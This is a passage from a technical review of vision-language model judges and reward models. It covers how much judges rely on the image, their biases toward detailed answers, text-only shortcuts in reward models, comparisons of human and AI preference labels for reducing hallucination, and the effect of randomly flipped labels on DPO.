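A judge can also reach a verdict from the text alone. When Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) removed the image in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, GPT-4o's accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell only from 61.1% to 57.9%. Across six judges, the image added between 1.9 and 4.0 points on VL-RewardBench and at most 2.9 points on an older test, MLLM-as-a-Judge. The judges were wrong on about 40% or more of the VL-RewardBench pairs, so seeing the image could have improved their accuracy much more than it did.

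In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) measured the same weakness in 26 judges, using 1,804 samples drawn from 29 existing benchmarks. Each judge scored a response from 1 to 10, then scored it again after the researchers had replaced the image with a black one, swapped it for an unrelated image or changed the question. A judge that uses all its inputs should lower the score. Bias-Deviation measures how far it does:

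Bias-Deviation = average of max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1)

Here y is the original score and ŷ is the score after the change. Suppose a judge scores a description of the kitchen 9 out of 10, then scores the same description 3 when the photograph is black. The score fell by 6 points out of a possible 8, so the Bias-Deviation is 0.75. If the judge gives it 9 again, or raises the score, the value is 0. Samples with an original score of 1 do not count because their score cannot fall.

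| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, with reasoning | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| o3 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| Average of all tested | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

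For a response that originally scored 9, a value of 0.19 corresponds to an average drop of about 1.5 points, and a value of 0.91 to a drop of more than 7. Nearly every judge lowered the score sharply when the answer did not fit the question, a mismatch visible in the text, but far fewer did when the answer did not fit the image. Training a model to judge didn't solve the problem, since LLaVA-Critic scored low. Using a larger model didn't solve it either, since the 7B version of LLaVA-Critic scored higher than the 72B version on both image tests.

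A judge asked for a number cannot report that the image is missing, so Lee and colleagues repeated the test with three judges and allowed them to answer "N/A". GPT-5 mini did so for 17% of the samples and Qwen3-VL-8B for 26%. On the remaining samples, both reacted even less to missing inputs than before, probably because they had answered "N/A" when they noticed the problem. Many unverifiable answers still received high scores.

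A judge might do well on the black-image test by noticing that a picture is missing, yet still misread the pictures it receives. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) found signs of this in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*. Four proprietary judges changed their verdicts in 77% of cases when the image was blank, but in only 57% when it was the wrong image.

### Did the judge miss the image, or only the edit?

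A more direct test changes a single fact in the image. Suppose a response says that a bar in a chart is at 40 when it is at 30. Khanbayov and Kurban edited the image to make the false claim true, left the text unchanged and checked whether the judge's verdict changed. Their Verdict Grounding Score is the share of verdicts that change after this kind of edit, minus the share that change after a harmless edit. A judge that never uses the image scores 0 on average, and one that responds correctly to every edit scores 1.

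However, a score near 0 could mean either that the judge ignores images or that it reads the original chart correctly but misses the edit. To tell these apart, Khanbayov and Kurban added a second test in which the judge sees the unedited image and scores a correct piece of reasoning and a copy with one planted visual error. The wording of the two versions is matched, so a judge that cannot use the image should score the correct one higher at most half the time.

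In an audit of nine judges on four datasets, six of the 36 combinations had a grounding score below 0.20 even though the judge detected planted errors more than half the time. In the most extreme case, which rests on only 22 science questions, Llama-3.2-Vision detected every planted error but had a grounding score of exactly 0. An auditor who relied on the grounding score would have rejected it as blind to the image.

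Under the paper's assumptions, the gap between a judge's error detection and grounding scores consists of missed edits and unstable verdicts. GPT-4o averaged 0.65 on error detection and 0.43 on grounding, a gap of 0.22. Missed edits account for 0.13 of that gap, and the remaining 0.09 is the rate at which its verdict also changed after a harmless edit. On the two larger datasets, the typical judge acted on only about half of the edits to details it could otherwise read.

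In the audit, Gemini-3.5-Flash detected 87% of the planted errors, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected only 50%. When Khanbayov and Kurban ran five open judges without images, the detection rate still reached 64% on one dataset, probably by chance in a small sample, so GPT-4o's 65% is not strong evidence that it read the images. The objection about subtle edits also has little force against MM-JudgeBias, because a black image is hard to miss.

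Neither of the audit's measures predicted how well judges did in a separate test on charts, where they had to select the best of several candidate responses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly in the audit but chose a visually wrong response 11% of the time, the lowest rate of any judge. VisualPRM-8B, a reward model with the second-highest grounding score, chose one 42% of the time. With so few judges, the lack of a pattern could be due to chance, but a low grounding score is not enough to rule out a judge.

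### Text-only shortcuts in trained reward models

A reward model trained on preference pairs can learn to ignore the image if the text alone reveals which response is preferred. Suppose most rejected responses in a training set contain inserted errors that read slightly oddly. The reward model can then tell them from the preferred responses by wording alone, but it will fail on responses from another source, where errors read as smoothly as the truth. Zou and colleagues cite 2025 research which found that relying on text-only cues during training made multimodal reward models generalise worse. The researchers countered this by giving more weight to training examples that require multimodal understanding.

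Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset cannot reveal such a shortcut, because those pairs contain the same textual cues. Training a second reward model without images would help reveal it. If that model does almost as well as the first, a model can do well on the dataset using only the text. The earlier DPO experiment with Bunny suggests that some preference datasets have this problem, since removing every image from training barely changed the hallucination score.

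### Checking a judge against human labels

A judge that matches human labels well on one kind of task may do badly on another. In their audit, Khanbayov and Kurban found that grounding varied more across tasks than across judges, and they warn against assuming that a judge validated on one benchmark will be reliable elsewhere.

Anyone choosing a judge would therefore benefit from having people label a few hundred pairs like those it will label, then comparing their labels with the judge's. Raw agreement also needs a baseline. If 80% of the responses contain a hallucination, a judge that marks every response as a hallucination will agree with people 80% of the time.

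### A preference for detail and other matters of form

Even a judge that can read the image may be swayed by how an answer is written. Zou and colleagues give an example in which a judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park. One answer correctly said that the image does not show the name, while the other invented a name and claimed that it was carved on a bench. The judge preferred the answer with the invented name, even though it answered that the name could not be determined when asked the question directly.

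To measure this preference, they had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, without seeing the image or considering whether the answers were true. They then compared each judge's accuracy on pairs where people preferred the more informative answer with its accuracy on pairs where people preferred the less informative one. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, the two accuracies differed by 59.0 points for GPT-4o and 40.6 points for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

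People preferred the less informative answer in only 32% of that benchmark's pairs, so GPT-4o's overall accuracy of 66.5% hides how poorly it did on those pairs. That accuracy and the 59-point difference imply that it was right about 85% of the time when people preferred the more informative answer, but only about 26% of the time when they preferred the less informative one. If the two kinds of pair were equally common, its accuracy would be about 56%, barely better than guessing.

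Length explains only part of the difference, which fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o and from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini-2.5-Flash when the answers were equally long. Pairs in which people prefer the plainer answer may also be harder in other ways, so a preference for detail may not explain all of the remaining difference. But when Zou and colleagues had judges write a corrected version of the answers before comparing them, accuracy rose by up to 9.8%, so the judges could evidently get more from the images than their usual verdicts reflected.

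Judges also respond to other features of a response's form. Lee and colleagues found that judges often preferred a wordier version of a response with the same meaning, and that they tended to score their own responses higher. In Hu and colleagues' reasoning task, where some responses contained images as well as text, GPT-5 agreed with people 88.2% of the time when they preferred the response with images, but only 38.9% of the time when they preferred the text-only one. GPT-4V's labels also favoured hedged wording, whose effect on training is discussed later.

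Better instructions may help judges weigh accuracy against form. Qiu, Guan and colleagues trained a model to write criteria for judging each pair of responses, then gave those criteria to other judges. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 43.3% on VL-RewardBench with its own criteria and 66.8% with the trained model's. However, the trained model saw both responses before writing its criteria, and it was rewarded for criteria that led another judge to the right verdict. The criteria may therefore partly reveal the right verdict instead of teaching the judge what to look for.

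### Which of these errors are systematic?

Asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but judges seem to make few of these. Hu and colleagues found that nine votes raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy only from 71.3% to 72.5%. If the nine verdicts had been independent, the majority would have been right about 92% of the time. Qwen3-VL did not improve, and Li, Wei and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL-72B became slightly worse with five votes.

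An error is systematic in the sense used here only if it follows a feature of the response, so an error that recurs on the same pair may not qualify. If a judge tends to overlook small objects, its errors are systematic, because it will reject true claims about those objects and its labels will consistently penalise descriptions that mention them. A judge may also misread the same blurred sign every time, yet across thousands of images such misreadings could favour no particular kind of response. The same would be true of miscounts that are too high as often as too low.

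Judges can prefer whichever response comes first, and Lee and colleagues found that judges differ widely in how much the order affects them. Shuffling the order easily turns this preference into random error. It doesn't correct the affected labels, but it stops them from favouring one type of response.

When a judge neglects the image, the direction of its errors depends on what it uses instead, which is likely to be how plausible or well written the text is. A sink is plausible in a kitchen even if the image shows none, so a judge that relies on the text will tend to accept the hallucinations that the model in training is most likely to produce. These errors are therefore probably systematic, though none of the tests above measured which false claims the judges accepted.

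The preference for informative answers is systematic, and it is especially harmful for hallucination labels because an invented detail makes a response look more informative. It applies mainly to judges that compare or rate whole responses. Claim-by-claim labelling prevents judges from rewarding informativeness, but it has the opposite bias described earlier, towards responses that make fewer claims.

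## Do models trained on AI labels hallucinate less than models trained on human labels?

In most direct comparisons, models trained on AI labels have hallucinated less than models trained on human labels, or about as much, even though AI judges make mistakes. But the two training sets almost always differ in other ways too. Their responses come from different models, and they often contain different numbers of pairs. These differences can affect hallucination more than whether a human or an AI chose the better response.

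### The same prompts with different responses

Yu, Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on three sets of preference pairs with the same images and prompts. The first was RLHF-V, the human-corrected dataset. For the second, LLaVA 1.5 7B answered the prompts several times, and LLaVA-NeXT 34B labelled its answers claim by claim. The third kept the rejected answers from the second but used the human-written texts from RLHF-V as the preferred answers.

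| Preferred response | Rejected response | Object HalBench responses with a hallucination (%) | Accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | No preference training | 54.5 | 73.5 |
| Human correction | Another model's original response | 28.5 | 76.4 |
| LLaVA's own answer, chosen by the judge | LLaVA's own answer | 10.1 | 80.1 |
| Human correction | LLaVA's own answer | 25.7 | 73.3 |

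With the AI judge's labels, the model hallucinated about a third as often as with the human data. More accurate labels cannot explain this difference. In the third set, a person had corrected every preferred response, which Yu, Zhang and colleagues say made the labels more precise, but the trained model still hallucinated more than twice as often as with the judge's labels. The researchers suspect that pairing human text with machine text adds shallow differences in wording, which DPO then learns.

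RLHF-V has a different weakness. The two versions of each response are similar in style, but the errors come from models other than LLaVA 1.5 7B. Muffin generated 38.7% of the responses, LLaVA 1.0 generated 28.8%, and three other models generated the rest.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues compared these models' average scores on MMHal-Bench's eight types of question to see whether the models make similar mistakes. LLaVA 1.5 7B's scores correlated at −0.09 with Muffin's and −0.08 with LLaVA 1.0's. The models therefore seem to do poorly on different types of question, but with only eight values per model, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.65.

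Training on another model's responses can still work well. Yu, Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.5 7B and three other models on pairs that OmniLMM had written and labelled. All four hallucinated less afterwards, and sometimes improved more than OmniLMM itself did. OmniLMM's scores by question type correlated with LLaVA 1.5 7B's at 0.81, so whether the two models make similar errors may matter more than whether the model being trained wrote the responses itself.

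The experiment did not include human labels for LLaVA 1.5 7B's own answers, so the gap between 28.5% and 10.1% may reflect the source of the responses at least as much as the source of the labels. The AI-labelled set may also have been larger, because the method keeps up to two pairs per prompt.

Amirloo and colleagues ran a similar test on RLHF-V's prompts with a newer model, LLaVA 1.6 7B, and found a much smaller difference. They trained one version on the human pairs. They trained the other on responses it generated throughout training, which LLaVA 1.6 34B (also called LLaVA-NeXT 34B) ranked. On MMHALBench-Vision, a version of MMHal-Bench whose grader is given the image, the two scored 3.26 and 3.27, up from 2.71 before training.

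The AI-labelled version kept more of the model's other abilities. Object coverage stayed at 68.1% with the AI labels but fell to 64.3% with the human data. On LLaVABench-in-the-Wild, which tests helpfulness, the model scored 79.7 with the AI labels and 70.6 with the human data. The model trained on human data did as well on the hallucination test, but its answers were less complete. The two experiments may not conflict, because they used different tests. Yu, Zhang and colleagues counted false objects in long descriptions, while MMHALBench-Vision grades answers to 96 questions.

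### Three datasets of equal size

Amirloo and colleagues also compared RLHF-V with two datasets made by GPT-4V. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V rated responses, and in POVID, it inserted errors into good answers. For each dataset, they trained LLaVA 1.6 7B with DPO on 5,000 randomly drawn pairs. The table below includes MM-Vet, which tests knowledge and visual reasoning.

| Training pairs | MMHALBench-Vision | MMHal-Bench, text-only grader | POPE | LLaVABench-in-the-Wild | MM-Vet | Object coverage (%) |
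|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | 2.95 | 86.4 | 80.9 | 43.9 | 68.1 |
| RLHF-V (human) | 3.35 | 3.25 | 84.4 | 72.1 | 39.7 | 64.7 |
| VLFeedback (GPT-4V) | 3.00 | 2.92 | 86.3 | 83.1 | 43.2 | 68.0 |
| POVID (GPT-4V) | 2.93 | 2.93 | 88.2 | 81.9 | 43.4 | 71.8 |

The model trained on human data scored best of the three on both versions of MMHal-Bench and worst on everything else. Its lower coverage and sharp fall on LLaVABench suggest that it learned to say less. Saying less probably doesn't explain the whole gain on MMHal-Bench, because that benchmark's grader gives higher scores to informative answers. The lower POPE score is harder to interpret, since POPE's labelling errors penalise a model that answers "no" more often.

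Some of these results depend on whether the datasets are the same size. With the full datasets and the text-only grader, POVID's 17,000 pairs gave a score of 3.16 and RLHF-V's 5,700 gave 3.15. At 5,000 pairs each, RLHF-V led by 0.32. When the grader could see the image, RLHF-V led in both cases. VLFeedback scored 2.99 on that test with its full 80,000 examples and 3.00 with 5,000 pairs.

The datasets still differ in their prompts, in who wrote the responses and in how their makers formed the pairs. Another experiment by Amirloo and colleagues shows how much the way pairs are formed can matter. They kept preferred responses from VLFeedback but replaced each rejected response with a copy of the preferred one into which GPT-4 had inserted errors. With 5,000 such pairs, the MMHALBench-Vision score rose from 3.00 to 3.33, almost the same as with the human corrections. The LLaVABench score also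 rose, to 86.7, and coverage was 68.7%.

The human data may therefore outperform VLFeedback because it pairs two nearly identical texts, and a model can also produce such pairs. However, the same kind of corruption scored only 2.96 when the prompts came from LLaVA's earlier training data, so the choice of prompts also matters. The comparison is also somewhat noisy, since 11 or 12 of the 96 answers moving from a score of 2 to a score of 5 could produce the whole 0.35-point lead. Amirloo and colleagues also tried several training settings for each method and reported the best result.

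### What can a reward model learn from each dataset?

For each of the three datasets, Amirloo and colleagues trained reward models based on LLaVA 1.5 7B and tested how often they picked the preferred response in pairs held back from training. They also tested LLaVA 1.6 34B as a judge on the same datasets, without training it on any of them. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Reward model or judge | POVID pairs | RLHF-V pairs | VLFeedback pairs |
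|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on POVID | 99 | 24 | 56 |
| Trained on RLHF-V | 12 | 86 | 52 |
| Trained on VLFeedback | 61 | 54 | 81 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B as a judge | 98.6 | 93.9 | 90.9 |

The reward model trained on RLHF-V identified the preferred response in only 12% of POVID pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It had evidently learned a feature that goes with the preferred response in one dataset and the rejected response in the other.

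Amirloo and colleagues suggest that the reward models learned to tell original text from edited text. The edited text is the preferred response in RLHF-V and the rejected one in POVID. Accuracy cannot be the feature the models learned, because both datasets mark the more accurate response as preferred.

In the kitchen example, a person might correct "a stove beside a sink" to "a stove beside a wooden table". A reward model that learned to favour edited text would get this pair right. If GPT-4V instead replaced the table with the sink, the same reward model would wrongly choose the sink. VLFeedback consists of whole responses that nobody edited, which would explain why both reward models scored close to chance on it.

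The untrained judge scored well on all three datasets, so the labels do not contradict one another. The failure to transfer comes from how the pairs were made, so it is not evidence that people and GPT-4V disagree about hallucination. Training one reward model on POVID and RLHF-V together removed the simple shortcut. That model picked the preferred response in 76% of RLHF-V's pairs, but still only 53% of VLFeedback's.

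Because of the shortcut, the model's responses collapsed when Amirloo and colleagues used a POVID-trained reward model for reinforcement learning. Training remained stable with a reward model trained on VLFeedback. Models trained with DPO could pick up the same shortcut, since they learn from the same pairs, but they evidently learned something more useful as well, because those trained on POVID and RLHF-V both improved on MMHALBench-Vision.

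### Comparisons between published models

The next table combines results from Yu, Zhang and colleagues with the earlier results for RLHF-V. The last two columns give the percentage of responses that contained a hallucination before and after training.

| Base model | Source of labels | Training | Object HalBench | MHumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin, 13B | People (RLHF-V) | 1,400 corrections, after fine-tuning on questions | 50.5 → 12.2 | 74.7 → 55.5 |
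| LLaVA 1.5, 7B | LLaVA-NeXT 34B | Four rounds of 4,000 prompts | 54.5 → 10.5 | 67.1 → 44.5 |
| OmniLMM, 12B | OmniLMM itself | Four rounds of 4,000 prompts | 19.4 → 4.5 | 52.7 → 35.6 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, 10B | GPT-4V (VLFeedback) | About 80,000 instructions | 40.4 → 27.1 | 61.0 → 54.1 |

The two models trained with RLAIF-V have the lowest hallucination rates after training, but they had advantages besides their labels. They learned from their own responses, which were regularly regenerated, and used many more prompts than the 1,400 corrections covered. OmniLMM also started with a much lower hallucination rate than the others. On MHumanEval, where people check the responses, training reduced the rate by a relative 34% for LLaVA and 26% for Muffin. That difference is modest given how much else varied.

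The ranking of two such models can depend on who runs the test. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) ran their own tests of published models in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*. On Object HalBench, Muffin with human corrections hallucinated in 8.5% of responses and LLaVA 1.5 7B with RLAIF-V in 9.9%, which reverses their order in the table above. In both the table and this test, the two models differ by only about four or five responses out of 300.

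The better model varied across other tests in the same comparison. LLaVA trained on AI labels hallucinated in 39.6% of its MMHal-Bench answers, compared with 56.2% for Muffin trained on human corrections. On AMBER's yes/no questions, Muffin was right 82.0% of the time and LLaVA 72.7%. Before training, their scores were closer, at 74.2% for Muffin and 71.8% for LLaVA.

Human corrections may be more effective per pair. Liu, Song and colleagues list 74,800 examples for RLAIF-V, over 50 times the 1,400 corrections in RLHF-V. But Muffin is a larger model with a different design, and *RLHF-V* found that its corrections helped LLaVA much less than they helped Muffin.

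Such tables can also misstate where labels came from. Liu, Song and colleagues list the feedback source for Sun and colleagues' model as "Self-Reward", but crowdworkers supplied its preference labels.

### Results from 2026

Zhang, Mao and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.5 7B separately on human-labelled and AI-labelled data, using the same loss and settings. Ordinary DPO on human-labelled pairs from RLHF-V reduced the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination from 34.7% to 22.9%. Training on AI-labelled pairs from RLAIF-V reduced it to 13.4%. The difference was larger on MMHal-Bench, where the hallucination rate was 60% after training on the human data and 38% after training on the AI data.

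This comparison uses the same base model and loss for both datasets, but the human set had 5,700 pairs and the AI set had 16,000, and their prompts and responses also differed. Zhang, Mao and colleagues also tried a modified loss that gives more weight to words in preferred responses that the model fails to connect with the image. On AMBER, this reduced the gap between human and AI data from 9.5 points to 4.9 (17.4% for human data and 12.5% for AI data). At least part of the human data's disadvantage therefore depended on the loss used in training.

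Zhang, Li and colleagues claim that their method, P²-DPO, outperforms human feedback without any outside labels. The method pairs a model's own responses to clearer and damaged images, and they used RLHF-V's prompts for it. The table gives the share of AMBER descriptions that contain a hallucination.

| Model | Before training (%) | DPO on human data (%) | P²-DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.4 | 34.5 | 26.7 |
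| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 39.1 | 39.5 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.0 | 29.3 | 24.9 |

P²-DPO also changes the loss, which may account for much of its advantage. In ablation tests with LLaVA, the complete method scored 29.3% (compared with 26.7% in the main results). Removing one added loss term raised the score to 33.1%, close to the 34.5% for ordinary DPO on human data.

Training on the human data also worked unusually badly in this study. Zhang, Mao and colleagues trained LLaVA on the same data with ordinary DPO, and its hallucination rate fell to 22.9%, lower than with P²-DPO. The human data also helped them reduce Qwen2.5-VL-3B's rate from 44.4% to 22.6%, whereas Zhang, Li and colleagues found no improvement. Differences in the test setup may explain some of the gap between the studies, but the starting rates were fairly similar. Training settings probably matter a great deal, and a new method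 can easily beat human feedback if the human-feedback model was poorly trained.

Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute the weak result to off-policy data. They scored how well each pair fitted the untrained model's own probabilities, with a negative score meaning a poor fit. Scores were negative for 68.3% of the human pairs, 8.5% of the pairs made with an enlarged crop and 44.2% of those made with a noisy image. However, they had already filtered their own method's pairs by the difference in probability between the two responses, which probably improved those pairs' scores. Pairs that fit poorly can also be useful, since a model has more to learn from pairs it would initially rank the wrong way round.

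The same paper compares human and synthetic data with the loss held fixed. LLaVA-1.5-7B was trained with V-DPO, a form of DPO that gives the image more influence, on either the human-labelled RLHF-V dataset or a synthetic one. The human data gave a lower hallucination rate on AMBER descriptions (27.3% against 30.5%), while the synthetic data gave a lower rate on MMHal-Bench (53% against 56%). The MMHal-Bench difference is only about three answers, so neither kind of data has a clear overall advantage here.

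### Does it help to combine human and AI labels?

Yu, Zhang and colleagues found that adding RLHF-V's human corrections to their AI-labelled pairs reduced hallucination further on Object HalBench. Adding pairs from HA-DPO, an earlier dataset built using rules, also helped. Human data can be useful even if it gives worse results alone, perhaps because people correct errors that the AI judge misses. The combined set also has more pairs and more variety, which could help regardless of who labelled them.

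Amirloo and colleagues tested a mixture in which each training example was equally likely to be a human pair from RLHF-V or a new pair labelled by LLaVA 1.6 34B. The mixture did not help, as the model scored 3.16 on MMHALBench-Vision, compared with 3.26 for human pairs alone and 3.27 for AI-labelled pairs alone. Its coverage and LLaVABench score were also slightly lower than with AI-labelled pairs alone. Because human pairs replaced some of the AI-labelled ones, the result does not rule out a benefit from adding human pairs to a full AI-labelled set.

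### What would a clean test hold fixed?

A controlled test would start with pairs of responses from the model being trained. People and an AI judge would label the same pairs separately, with the same instructions and the same rule for ties. Researchers would then train one copy of the model on each set of labels, using the same loss, settings and number of rounds, so that only the labels differed. Repeating each training run with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

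The tests would also need to separate accuracy from style. Liang and colleagues found that preferred responses in VLFeedback contained more hedges even when the responses differed in length by at most 15%. Models trained on two sets of labels for the same pairs could therefore learn different wording, which a GPT grader might reward. Using human graders or a test that needs no judge would reduce this problem, and measuring object coverage would show whether one model simply described less.

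Human corrections are poorly suited to such a test because the person who labels the pair also writes the preferred response, so a model would still learn from human-edited text even if a judge relabelled the pair. The 10,000 comparisons from Sun and colleagues would suit it better because a model wrote both responses and crowdworkers only chose between them.

Amirloo and colleagues had LLaVA 1.6 34B label held-out preference pairs from RLHF-V. Its labels matched 93.9% of the human labels, compared with 81.9% for the 7B version. But they did not train a model on the AI labels for those pairs, so the effect of the disagreements on hallucination is unknown.

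With 93.9% agreement, only about 305 labels in a set of 5,000 pairs would differ, so the two trained models might behave almost identically. If both hallucinated in about 20% of AMBER's 1,004 descriptions, a gap of up to roughly 3.5 points between them could be due to chance. A set with more disagreement would make an effect easier to detect. GPT-4o agreed with people on only 74% of a sample from MM-RLHF, so relabeling that dataset with it might change about a quarter of the labels.

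## What happens when labels are flipped at random?

GPT-4o disagreed with people on about a quarter of the pairs sampled from MM-RLHF, but we can't tell from that figure alone how much worse a model trained on GPT-4o's labels would be. Researchers can measure the harm more directly by taking labels they trust, flipping a known share at random and training on them. Random flips are simpler than a judge's real errors, and their average effect on DPO can be derived from its loss function.

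### What flips do to the DPO loss

Let y₁ be the truly better response in a pair and y₂ the worse one. The scaled margin is the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss:

m = β [ log( π(y₁) / π_ref(y₁) ) − log( π(y₂) / π_ref(y₂) ) ]

A positive margin means that training has moved the model towards the better response. If the label is right, the loss is −log σ(m). If it is wrong, the two responses trade places and the loss is −log σ(−m). At a flip rate of ε, the average loss is therefore

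L(m) = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

The slope of the first logarithmic loss is σ(m) − 1 and the slope of the second is σ(m). Weighting them by how often each occurs gives

dL/dm = (1 − ε)(σ(m) − 1) + ε σ(m) = σ(m) − (1 − ε)

Before training, m is 0 and σ(m) is 0.5, so the slope is −(1 − 2ε)/2, compared with −1/2 without flips. Flips therefore multiply the initial pull towards the better response by 1 − 2ε, because each wrong label cancels a correct one. With 10,000 labels and a flip rate of 0.2, 8,000 labels pull towards the better response and 2,000 pull away from it, so the net pull equals that of 6,000 correct labels.

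Flips also limit how far the margin can grow. Without them, more training always raises the margin because the slope never reaches zero. If a fraction ε of the labels is flipped, the slope reaches zero when σ(m) = 1 − ε, or m = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 at a flip rate of 0.2. At that point, each correct label raises the margin with a weight of 0.2 and each wrong one lowers it with a weight of 0.8, so 8,000 correct labels balance 2,000 wrong ones. Wrong labels gain weight as the model improves because DPO gives the most weight to pairs where the label contradicts the model's preference.

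The last column of the table shows how many times larger the probability ratio π(y₁)/π(y₂) is at the limit than under the reference model, if β is 0.1.

| Flip rate ε | Initial pull (no flips = 1) | Margin where training settles | Growth of π(y₁)/π(y₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | No limit | No limit |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 2.20 | 3.5 billion times |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 1.39 | 1 million times |
| 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 1,200 times |
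| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 58 times |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | None |

The limit on the margin is not much of a problem in itself. In the kitchen example, the sink response started out twice as probable as the table response, but training with a flip rate of 0.4 would still leave the table response 29 times as probable as the sink response.

The calculation assumes that every label flips independently with the same probability and that one response in each pair is truly better. It also averages over many labels, whereas a real dataset usually has one label per pair, so the average describes a group of similar pairs whose margins rise and fall together. A model that trains long enough to memorise single pairs can instead push each margin toward that pair's label, even when the label is wrong. Many training runs also stop before the margin settles.

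*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) gives an equivalent formula for a variant of DPO in which each label is a probability. If a label gives the probability that y₁ is better as p, the slope is σ(m) − p. So, on average, flipping 10% of labels has the same effect on DPO as making every correct label only 90% certain.

### How much worse do text models become?

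The most detailed measurements come from text-only models. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained T5-Large, a small language model with 770 million parameters, on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a conversation. For each prompt, the model wrote eight responses, which the researchers grouped at random into four pairs.

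A reward model based on the larger T5-XXL defined which response in each pair was better, so the researchers knew exactly how many labels were wrong. After DPO, the same reward model compared the trained model's responses to new prompts with those of the model before DPO. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the trained model's response scored higher, so 50% means no improvement.

Gao and colleagues produced wrong labels in three ways:

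- Random noise flips every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise picks y₁ with probability σ((r₁ − r₂)/T), where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards and a higher T means more noise. This imitates a person who is unsure when the responses are similar.
- Gaussian noise adds a random error to each reward before comparing them, which imitates an inaccurate reward model.

Wrong labels did little harm at low flip rates. Below a flip rate of 0.3, flipping another ten percentage points of the labels lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 0.4, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at a flip rate of 0.45, where the win rate was above 50%, but at 0.5 it made the model worse. At 0.5, the effects of correct and flipped labels cancel on average, but they never cancel exactly in a finite dataset. Training therefore still changes the model, and an arbitrary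 change is more likely to damage a working model than to improve it.

Random, stochastic and Gaussian noise did about the same harm at equal flip rates. This is somewhat surprising, because stochastic and Gaussian noise mostly flip labels on close pairs, where the wrong choice is nearly as good as the right one, while random noise flips labels on clear-cut pairs just as often. Gao and colleagues conclude that the rate of noise matters and the type does not. But none of the three types is biased toward a feature such as length or wording, so the conclusion does not extend to judges with a consistent bias.

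The type of noise did affect whether filtering helped. Keeping only pairs with a clear difference in reward improved results under stochastic and Gaussian noise, even though it discarded more than half of the data. It did not help with random noise, because the remaining pairs had the same share of wrong labels as before. Using a higher β to keep the model closer to its starting point did not help in general.

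Gao and colleagues cite error rates of 20% to 40% for the preference data used to train text models, so some real datasets are near the steep part of the curve. The error rates of multimodal judges varied at least as widely in the tests described earlier.

DPO's performance fell even less in a second test with randomly flipped labels. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, to write plans for everyday goals such as seeing a film. The larger PaLM 2-L labelled about 60,000 pairs of plans and judged the trained model's plans against its own on 861 test goals.

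| Training | Win rate against PaLM 2-L (%) |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 47.7 |
| DPO, no added flips | 83.2 |
| DPO, 10% flipped | 83.0 |
| DPO, 20% flipped | 81.5 |
| DPO, 30% flipped | 79.6 |

With 30% of the labels flipped, the model kept 90% of the improvement from preference training. The researchers ran each setting only once, and with 861 goals, even the whole drop of 3.6 points is at the edge of what chance could produce. They also used AI ratings to choose the best of the last four saved versions of each model, which may have hidden some of the harm from the flipped labels.

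These labels may also have been unusually easy to learn. Each training pair contained one plan written by a person and one by PaLM 2-L. A model trained with DPO identified the preferred plan in 94% of such pairs, but in only 62% to 66% of pairs that matched a PaLM 2-L plan with one from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. The human and PaLM 2-L plans probably differed in obvious ways, which a model should be able to learn even when many labels are wrong.

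### Why the damage comes late

The initial pull falls linearly as the flip rate rises, but win rates barely change at first. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) helps explain the difference with a theory about how often the trained model's margin has the wrong sign on new pairs. A weak pull in the right direction still gives the right sign, so errors become common only when the pull is so weak that chance imbalances among the flipped labels can outweigh it.

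Im and Li represent each prompt as a point on a high-dimensional sphere. The points form two clusters. In one cluster the better response is a certain token, and in the other it is the opposite token. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the error rate on new pairs stays close to zero, with high probability, as long as

ε ≤ 1/2 − C × (2 + γ)/γ × √(log N / N)

Here N is the number of training pairs, γ measures how tight the clusters are and C is a constant. The last term shrinks as N grows, so a large enough dataset can tolerate flip rates close to 0.5. Beyond that, the error rate rises roughly linearly to 50% at a flip rate of 0.5. The result applies to DPO and several related losses after a limited amount of training, which is closer to normal practice than training until the loss is as small as possible, as some theories assume.

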